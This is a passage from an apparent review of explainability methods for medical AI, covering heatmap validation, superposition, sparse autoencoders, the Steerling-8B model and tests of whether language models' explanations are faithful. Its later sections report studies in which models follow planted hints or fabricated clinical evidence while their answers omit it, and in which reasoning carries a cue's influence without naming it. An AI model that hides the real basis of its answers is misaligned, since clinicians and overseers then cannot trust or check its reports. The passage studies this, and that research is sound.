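The most striking result was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest pixel in the heatmap fell on a device in only 36% of cases. Either the networks recognised the devices from something else in the image or the heatmaps marked the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine which from their comparison, because it measures plausibility. If a network detected pneumothorax from chest drains, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the drains would be counted as failing to locate the pneumothorax. They also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the networks were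 more confident.

The results for breast imaging are similar. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study in which the brightest point fell inside the lesion in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 30% for its variant Grad-CAM++ and 35% for another variant, Eigen-CAM. Most developers never make such a comparison. The same review cites a survey of 490 deep learning studies in radiology up to January 2021, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured their quality. More recent work may not be much better. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and reports that radiologists or other experts had not evaluated most of the heatmaps. However, this review is small and its text still contains drafting notes.

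### Vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them, a step called attention. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight-randomisation test on HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT passed because its heatmaps changed a great deal when its weights were randomised. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that.

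Cedro and Chlebus (2026) made a broader comparison, with less encouraging results, in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers on COVID-19 X-rays, pneumothorax X-rays and photographs of pets. They then made heatmaps with five methods, including the three described above, and scored how well each heatmap matched an outline of the infection, pneumothorax or animal. Some networks predicted accurately even though their heatmaps scored close to zero, and heatmaps from larger networks mostly scored no better than those from smaller ones. Starting from a network already trained on other images made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently bring them closer to the outlines.

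A score near zero is more surprising when the outlined area fills more of the image. One of the study's measures takes the heatmap's brightest pixels, as many as the outline contains, and calculates the share that fall inside the outline. A random heatmap would score about 0.014 on the pneumothorax images, where the outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, and about 0.30 on the pet images, where they cover 30%.

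Grad-CAM is also poorly suited to transformers. By the last layer, the patches have exchanged information many times, so the activations at one position can describe something elsewhere in the image. The standard vision transformer also computes its answer only from an extra slot, the class token, so changing a patch's activations after the last exchange can't affect the score, as with the top-left cell in the second version of the Grad-CAM example. Cedro and Chlebus take their transformer maps from this stage, as is common practice. Unless their networks use the patches in some other way, a poor Grad-CAM score for a transformer may reflect the method more than the network.

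### Can heatmaps catch gross errors?

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these results. They argue that a heatmap can expose a badly wrong decision even if it can't confirm a correct one. If the brightest region on a chest X-ray is a label in the corner, something is probably wrong, and even a rough map can show it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls a correct answer based on the wrong part of the image an immediate red flag, and describes heatmaps as useful mainly for checking the black boxes that hospitals already use.

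Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network often mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. It had learned this bias from the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

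The heatmaps led the researchers to the right suspicion, but a highlighted face alone would have been weak evidence, since a face is conspicuous in almost any portrait. The pattern of mistakes and the result of retraining were much stronger evidence. DeGrave and colleagues likewise needed their editing experiment to confirm what the heatmaps had suggested about the COVID-19 networks.

Heatmaps are a poor way to detect a faulty network if they highlight a label in the image whether or not the network relies on it, as they mostly did in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. A hospital that treated every highlighted label as a sign of a faulty network would raise many false alarms.

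Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could pick the better of two networks from heatmaps alone. They showed 54 online workers maps from both networks for photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated the more accurate network 1.27 points more reliable with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Since neither kind of map depends much on the learned weights, the workers may have been responding to differences between the two network designs, which a test of one pair of networks can't rule out.

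Heatmaps can also fail to reveal a shortcut that lies close to the disease. A chest drain often ends near the collapsed lung it treats, so the drain and the lung edge may fall in the same 2.5 cm cell of a Grad-CAM map. A radiologist would then see the right area highlighted and have no reason to suspect that the model had relied on the drain.

A bright label in the corner is still worth investigating, because a developer can easily check it by editing the image. But some shortcuts, such as the image sharpness that separated the cases in COVIDx, don't correspond to any patch on a heatmap. A developer would have to blur or sharpen the whole image to find out whether a network relies on sharpness.

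## Are larger networks easier to explain?

Attributions, probes and heatmaps leave the trained network unchanged. Another approach is to change the network, most simply by making it bigger. Networks are already too large to read, but a larger one might be easier to explain for two reasons. It has room for each feature to have its own unit, so a person could study the units one at a time. Image networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, which suggests that they may rely on features people would recognise.

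### Superposition

The first hope depends on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small artificial networks in 2022.

Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three findings. It can use three equally spaced directions: (0.5, 0.87) for a chest drain, (0.5, −0.87) for fluid around the lungs, and (−1, 0) for an enlarged heart. To read off a finding, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that finding's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

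| Findings in the X-ray | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Drain reading | Fluid reading | Heart reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluid | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drain and fluid | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are perfect as long as only one finding is present. When a drain and fluid occur together, both readings fall to half, so the arrangement works best for findings that rarely coincide. It also makes the units hard to interpret, because the X-rays that activate unit 1 would include both drains and fluid.

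With a third unit, each finding could have its own unit. But ordinary training doesn't require this, and the network could instead store a fourth and fifth finding if that reduced its errors.

### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human participants to test whether larger networks are easier to explain. They chose nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. The researchers drew 767 units at random, roughly 84 from each network.

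For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Participants were right about 80% of the time whichever network the unit came from, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically important difference between any of the networks. Neither more weights nor more training images improved participants' accuracy, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The nine networks included a ResNet-50 and a version of it with wider layers, which is the closest the study came to testing superposition directly.

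Even the 80% overstates how well participants understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell close to chance when the examples were synthetic images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The participants understood how a unit responds to extreme images better than how it responds to ordinary ones.

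The study found one hint in favour of scale. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in networks of the same designs trained on one million images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones.

A more basic limitation is that the test evaluates units one at a time. If features lie along directions that combine several units, as in the drain example, a larger network could have cleaner features without having cleaner units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions. They grouped the activations of one layer into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by finding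 the five images that activated it most and using a program to measure how alike those images were.

The directions scored higher than the single units, as superposition predicts. This is partly due to the method, because clustering looks for groups of images that the network treats alike. Klindt and colleagues also checked their automatic score against the human answers from the 2023 experiment. The score agreed with people's answers fairly well in early layers (an AUC of up to 0.71) and less well in later ones, so they limited their main analysis to an early layer of one network. A medical network would be more likely to represent something like a collapsed lung in its later layers, which remain harder to assess.

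### Do larger networks give better heatmaps?

Network size did little to improve heatmaps in Cedro and Chlebus's tests, and many heatmaps scored close to chance. The table gives the Grad-CAM scores for the smallest and largest network in each family. The scores measure relevance rank accuracy, which is the share of a heatmap's brightest pixels that fall inside the outline of the infection, pet or pneumothorax.

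| Network | Weights (millions) | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heatmap | – | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.221 | 0.383 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.016 |

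The score of 0.31 for the pets is barely above the 0.30 that a random heatmap would get. The pneumothorax scores are close to chance for every network, partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. At this image size, one cell in standard ResNets and DenseNets covers 1,024 pixels, while the average pneumothorax outline covers only 709.

Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons across the three families, three datasets, five heatmap methods and two measures. In 48, size made no statistically significant difference. In the other 42, the largest network came first 11 times, and a smaller one matched or beat it 31 times. Eleven out of 42 is no better than chance, which would put the largest network first a quarter of the time in the family of four, a third of the time in the family of three and half the time in the pair of transformers.

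Deeper networks did score clearly higher in some comparisons. On the COVID-19 X-rays, DenseNet-201 scored 0.32 with Grad-CAM, against 0.22 for DenseNet-121. On the pet images, ResNet-101 scored higher than the smaller ResNets trained the same way. But a ResNet-50 pretrained on a million everyday photographs scored 0.46 on those images, with little more than half the weights of ResNet-101. The heatmaps of the larger ResNets and DenseNets also mostly changed more when the researchers randomised some of the network's weights, so they depended more on what the network had learned. The two transformers mostly showed the opposite pattern.

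A larger network was unlikely to help much on these datasets, which contain only 4,369 to 12,047 images. The larger networks were hardly more accurate. For example, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both had an AUC of 0.86 on the pneumothorax X-rays. If a larger network learns nothing more about the disease, there is no reason to expect its heatmaps to improve. Because the scores measure plausibility, a larger network could also have more faithful heatmaps without scoring higher. Still, these results give a hospital choosing between two similarly accurate models no reason to expect better heatmaps from the larger one.

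### Sparse autoencoders and sparse weights

If ordinary training doesn't separate the features, researchers can try to separate them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

As in Grad-CAM, ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and W, b, D and c are learned in training. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

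In the drain example, the autoencoder would have to represent two units with three features. For an X-ray with only a drain, the list (1, 0, 0) rebuilds the activations exactly. So does (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is also the one a person would want.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of the features it finds. If a feature's true strength is 1, the loss for an estimate f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. The autoencoder also does not name the features, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one and decide what those images have in common.

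Abdulaal and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays in 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an X-ray network and used a language model to describe each feature from radiologists' reports on the images that activated it. For a new X-ray, they assembled a draft report from the descriptions of the features it activated. A radiologist can trace each statement in the draft to a feature, but the description may be wrong. If most X-rays with drains come with reports of a pneumothorax, the language model could give the label "pneumothorax" to a feature that detects drains.

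Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, doubt that networks compute with such features. They cite experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some common tests. They work for Guide Labs, which sells a different approach, but their objections are serious. Klindt and colleagues also found that their simple clustering gave more interpretable directions than a sparse autoencoder did, though only in one early layer.

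Even a feature with a convincing label may have little control over the output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the language model Qwen as it read 400 short medical cases. Qwen had to recognise the 144 cases in which the patient was in danger, and it missed 79. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with danger. When they set the 20 most strongly associated features to their typical levels in the cases Qwen had caught, none of Qwen's answers changed.

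This result is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general, because this one was poor. It had fewer than four training examples per feature, and about 1,455 features were active at once, so its activations were not very sparse. Some of the associations may also have been shortcuts. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A feature that only distinguished the doctor's writing from the patients' would have counted as associated with danger.

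Researchers can also build the sparsity into the network. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so each unit connected to only a few others. They cut each network down to the parts it needed for one small task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string in code, and could often trace by hand how those parts worked. Setting more weights to zero made the networks easier to understand but less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

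### Steerling-8B

The strongest claim that size helps comes from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that was trained to be interpretable from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model's release in February, and the paper by Madsen and colleagues followed in August.

Steerling has an extra part, the concept module, just before the step that chooses the next words. (Concept bottlenecks in medicine, which predict named findings before a diagnosis, use a similar idea.) The module splits the activations h into three parts:

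h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + k_nK_n

Each K is a direction the model has learned for one of about 33,000 labelled concepts, and each k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active that concept is. The term û has the same form but uses unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score of any possible word is the sum of contributions from each labelled concept, each unlabelled concept and the remainder.

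This sum is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. It would be exact for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones, so any value in the split has to come from the training. A separate program first labelled the training text with concepts, passage by passage, and the model learned to predict those labels as well as the words. The developers randomly removed ε so that the model couldn't depend on it, and they penalised overlap between k̂ and û. They also sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels. This discourages leakage, where a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to its stated meaning.

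To find out what the module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without it, at four levels of computing power spanning three orders of magnitude. One type writes from left to right, while the other, which Steerling uses, fills in masked words. At each level they trained four to six model sizes and estimated the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. They then fitted a curve:

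lowest loss = a × (computing power)^−α

A larger α means the loss falls faster as computing power grows. Adding the module changed α from 0.060 to 0.070 for the left-to-right models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the others. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

Taken literally, these exponents would imply that models with the module eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues offer a better explanation. All the models have the same list of concepts, so the module takes up about 89% of the weights in a model of ten million and only 4% in Steerling. This badly handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The safer conclusion is that the module's performance penalty didn't visibly grow within the range tested. Steerling's average score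 on standard tests came within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Does Steerling become easier to understand with size?

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models are more interpretable on four measures they defined themselves. For each measure, they fitted a curve to the small models' values, used it to predict Steerling's value, and compared the prediction with the actual value.

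| Measure | Better when | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that passes through concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with computing power in both types of model. The first two depended mostly on the number of weights and the fourth mostly on the amount of training text. The predictions are less certain than they appear in the table, because a second type of curve, which treats model size and training text separately, predicted 0.62 for the overlap.

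The share of 0.876 includes unlabelled concepts, so it does not mean that people could understand nearly 88% of an output. For example, if labelled concepts contributed 0.5 to a word's score, unlabelled ones 3.9 and the remainder 0.6, the share would be 4.4/5.0 = 0.88, even though labelled concepts contributed only a tenth of the score.

The detection error of 0.002 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it is an average over all the labelled concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If ten of the 33,000 concepts applied to each passage, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003.

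The fourth measure is more informative because the developers didn't train the model to do well on it. Another language model rates how well a concept's label fits the words that the concept's direction makes most likely. The rating of 3.77 out of 5 suggests that many of the labels are reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a concept controls an answer in which it is active.

Basu and colleagues tested this control in March 2026, before the August paper. They gave Steerling the same 400 medical cases. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with its type of danger and set those concepts' activations to various levels. The results below are for the 132 dangerous cases that the doctor wrote.

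| Change to the concepts | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost | Dangerous cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Danger-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

Choosing relevant concepts was no better than choosing random ones (p = 0.84), and both made the model worse overall. The middle row shows the best result across five levels, which came from switching the danger-related concepts off, the opposite of what you would expect from their labels.

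The experiment is a fair warning, but Guide Labs could raise several objections. Basu and colleagues overwrote the activations inside the concept module, while the company's method adds a concept's direction at many earlier layers and adjusts the strength for each concept. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but the company drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so some dangers may have had no suitable concept. The original answers were also generated with some randomness, so rerunning the model without any changes might have altered some of them.

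There is little other independent evidence. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) redraws Steerling's design as a diagram and calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, but it does not test whether the model's concepts match their labels.

### Why the results are compatible

Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves with size, while the two studies of image networks found no such trend. Both can be right, because a network can improve on one measure of interpretability without improving on the others. Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict the response of a single unit, Cedro and Chlebus measured whether a heatmap fell inside an outline, and Madsen and colleagues measured how well a purpose-built module performed. Steerling's concepts, for example, are directions spread over many units,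 so its single units could be no easier to understand.

The networks were also trained differently. An X-ray classifier's loss depends only on its diagnoses, so a separate unit for drains would not lower it. Steerling's loss depends partly on how well it detects labelled concepts and keeps them separate from unlabelled ones. Larger models generally do better at what their developers train them to do, and three of the four measures closely match training targets. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers fit this pattern, since size helped once the developers had forced most of the weights to zero.

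These studies also compared a narrow range of sizes. The largest network in the 2023 study had 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and within Cedro and Chlebus's families the ratio was never more than four. If explainability improves gradually over a thousandfold increase in computing power, the improvement might not be visible in these comparisons. A fairer test for medicine would be to train X-ray networks of many sizes on the same images, half of the networks with labelled concepts and half without, and then ask radiologists to predict how each network's diagnosis would change after an edit to the image.

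## Can large language models explain their own answers?

Larger networks have also made it possible for a model to give its reasons in words, which a small X-ray classifier can't do. A doctor can ask a large language model why it flagged possible heart disease, and it might reply that the patient is 62 and gets chest pain on exercise. This is much easier to read than a heatmap or a list of Shapley values. But language models learn from human-written text, so their explanations tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

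### Reasons after the answer and before it

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time and computes each from everything before it. If q is the question and a is the answer, the written reasons (e or r) can come in either order:

answer first: a = f(q), then e = g(q, a)

reasoning first: r = g(q), then a = f(q, r)

When a large language model answers before explaining, the explanation can't have affected the answer. The explanation might still be accurate, because the model can use its activations from earlier words as it writes. However, training mostly rewards text that people would write or approve of, and a person might reach the same answer for different reasons. A model that rated a pneumonia patient as low risk because of asthma could cite the patient's youth instead, as a doctor might.

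When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, researchers call that reasoning a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write a lot of it. The answer can depend on the reasoning, which is now part of the model's input, but the model can also ignore it and answer straight from the question. Something in the question can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Doctors may not see the reasoning, since the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full text, as Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*.

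### Three ways to measure faithfulness

Nobody can compare a paragraph of English with billions of weights directly, so researchers check whether the model behaves as the paragraph implies.

One way is to plant a hint, as Turpin and colleagues did in 2023. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a pointer to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is very probably the reason. The score is

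(switched answers where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

The test is appealing because the researcher knows what the explanation should mention. But it only checks whether the explanation omits the hint, and it cannot be scored when the model ignores the hint.

A second way to test a model's explanation is to ask for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would reverse its answer. Suppose a model answers that a man in his forties does not have heart disease. His description lists chest pain that doesn't resemble angina, no chest pain on exercise, and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. When the researcher asks for a counterfactual, the model changes "no chest pain on exercise" to "chest pain on exercise". The researcher then submits the edited description in a new session. If the model now answers "heart disease",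 the explanation passes, because changing that finding does change the answer for this patient. If the answer stays the same, the model has misdescribed its own behaviour. A model whose edits reverse its answer for 80 of 100 patients scores 0.80.

A large edit makes this test too easy to pass. If the model rewrote the man's case to describe a textbook heart attack, its answer would almost certainly change, but the researcher would not learn which finding mattered. Studies therefore also measure how close the edited text is to the original.

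The third way is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used other language models as the predictors. Each predictor saw a case, the first model's answer, and a second case that differed in one or two features. It guessed the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

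normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The normalised gain was therefore 0.0955/0.275, or about 35%.

### Does size make explanations more faithful?

Three studies from 2026 applied these tests to models of different sizes, and each got a different answer. Mayne and colleagues published theirs in February. In March, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reported a hint test with 498 general-knowledge and science questions and six kinds of hint. In September, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reported a counterfactual test in which models edited film reviews and short statements to reverse their own classifications.

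| Study | Models | Faithfulness | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues (prediction) | 18, from 0.6 billion weights upwards | Normalised gain of 11% to 37% | Rises in two open families, no clear trend in commercial ones |
| Young (hints) | 12 reasoning models, 7 to 685 billion weights | 40% to 90% of switched answers acknowledge the hint | Almost none (R² = 0.07) |
| Kalyvas and colleagues (counterfactuals) | 10, from 1 to 72 billion weights | 3% to 97% of edits reverse the answer | 11.9 percentage points per doubling (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7) |

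Much of the disagreement probably comes from the range of model sizes. The 11.9-point figure is an average over a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Averaged over both tasks and all prompts, the Llama models' edits worked 12% of the time at 1 billion weights, 77% at 8 billion and 89% at 70 billion, a gain of about 22 points per doubling up to 8 billion and about 4 after that. The Qwen models in the same study went from 32% at 1.5 billion to 79% at 7 billion and 90% at 72 billion.

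Mayne and colleagues' results have a similar shape. In the Gemma family, the normalised gain doubled from 18% at 1 billion weights to 37% at 4 billion, then stayed at about 34% or 35% up to 27 billion. Young's smallest model had 7 billion weights, so his study starts roughly where the curves in the other two flatten out. (Many of his models use only some of their weights for each word. He measured size by the weights in use, which ranged from 3 to 37 billion.)

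Young also compared models from nine developers, so the models differed in training as well as size. Two models with 32 billion weights acknowledged hints 56% and 81% of the time. Such large differences between models of equal size would make a modest effect of size hard to detect in a sample of 12. Kalyvas and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within a family.

The definitions also differ. Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends largely on what training has taught it to mention. In a keyword count, 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces referred to the hint, but none of its final answers did. Editing a text to reverse its classification takes writing skill, which small models may lack, but it doesn't clearly take self-knowledge. Anyone can rewrite a negative film review as a positive one, and any competent model will then classify it as positive. A useful control would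 be to have a different model write the edits.

Mayne and colleagues ran such a control for the prediction test. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided roughly 90% of the improvement in predictions, and the models' own explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. This advantage was consistent across five families, which suggests that models have some private information about their own decisions but that their explanations convey little of it.

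Some of the remaining benefit comes from correcting the predictors. Without an explanation, they often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same, and explanations made this mistake much less common. But explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases. In the breast cancer cases, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy as when they did not. There was no such increase when the patients differed in tumour grade, which affected the models' answers most.

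Absolute scores on the hint test should be read with caution. Young used two automatic systems to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. His results give only weak support to his claim that the models' relative rankings are stable, since OLMo-3.1-32B came third according to one system and ninth according to the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in his study and 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.

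Making an explanation look better doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues had models list the words behind their answer and then edit only those words. In 15 of 20 settings, the edits more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked, but they did not consistently reverse more answers.

### Testing medical explanations with hints

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate such reasoning. Most existing tests use exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When they added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the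 time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases but still followed it 80% of the time. The other two models almost never acknowledged it.

In a hospital, false information in a patient's record is more common than a bare hint of this kind. A mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 medical questions to compare a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the answer was correct. They checked what the models disclosed on 1,153 of the questions.

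| Model | Wrong answers after fabricated evidence | Wrong answers after bare assertion | Responses that mention the evidence | Responses that mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion weights) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The models mentioned the more misleading cue less often. Their reasoning was far more informative than their responses, and the cue appeared in 81% to 98% of reasoning texts. When given guidance on what to look for, another language model caught 78% of corrupted decisions from an open model's reasoning, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone.

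In Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, the Qwen models' short explanations to users (135 words on average) were more helpful than their reasoning (722 words). A doctor who wants to know how the model would treat a similar patient may therefore do better with the short explanation, but a hospital that wants to detect outside influence should ask for the full reasoning.

What happens when the reasoning never mentions the cue? Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such texts from DeepSeek-R1, all of which ended in the planted answer. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish 30 times. With fabricated evidence, the planted answer became the more likely outcome about a third of the way through the original reasoning. With a bare assertion, this happened about 70% of the way through. The words had therefore carried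 the cue's influence without naming it. Reasoning can affect the answer and still hide why the model reasoned that way. (Models may normally commit to an answer late, so the timing for bare assertions is harder to interpret.)

### Removing the reasons a model cites

Another medical test resembles the counterfactual one, but the researchers edit the question themselves. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote a passage from the question for each step of their reasoning, then blacked out one passage at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed for 23.3% of concepts.

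Bolla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the description did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The researchers conclude that the model had cited the facial features without using them.

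That conclusion is too strong because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. As with permutation importance, removing one clue may not change the model's answer even if the model uses it. Removing the facial features and the heart defect separately and then together would show whether either could substitute for the other.

Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of right ones. They call this the correctness paradox and take it as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts. Overlapping clues could also explain the result. So could low confidence, because answers given with low confidence change after almost any edit and are wrong more often. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures sensitivity to edits and can't reveal the mechanism inside the model.

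Afolabi and colleagues argue that blacking out passages helped more often than it hurt, which would be strange if the models needed those passages. They compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its share of wrong answers that became right is based on only eight questions. The average accuracy of all three models fell by one to five percentage points, so the redactions did more harm than good overall.

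### Explanations of images

A model that reads both images and text may also write a fluent description of an X-ray that depends little on the X-ray itself. Researchers have adapted the hint test by adding a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Subhrajyoti Basu (2026) instead changes clinically meaningful details in what two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, have written about an image, then feeds the altered text back to see whether the answer changes to match. If a model had written "left lung" and gave the same answer after an edit to "right lung", it would not be relying on that part of its reasoning.

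Prompting a large vision-language model to identify the parts of an image behind its answer is not reliable. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that prompting, like methods based on gradients and attention, often missed the regions that drove the model's answers about chest X-rays.

A more direct way to check a model's explanation is to hide the evidence. *CheXthought* (2026) describes tests on 300 chest X-rays in which the researchers withhold the image, blur it, or black out the region that matters for the diagnosis. If a model still describes the edge of a collapsed lung when that part of the image is black, its description can't be based on that part.

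## Can a network be trained to report the findings behind a diagnosis?

Developers can train an ordinary image network to report findings, even though it can't write sentences, by giving it a separate output for each finding they care about, such as the sharpness of a nodule's edge, and training these outputs along with the diagnosis. Each extra output is a side task, a technique that was not originally meant for explaining decisions.

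### Lab results as extra targets

The records of the 14,199 pneumonia patients contain 30 measurements that doctors usually have before admission, such as age and pulse, and 35 lab results that arrive only afterwards. A model that helps decide whom to admit can't take the lab results as inputs, so Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, used them as extra targets. Their network took the 30 early measurements and learned to predict both the lab results and the patient's risk of dying.

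All the outputs read the same hidden units, which form the network's shared body, and each output has its own weights on top. Training reduces a total loss:

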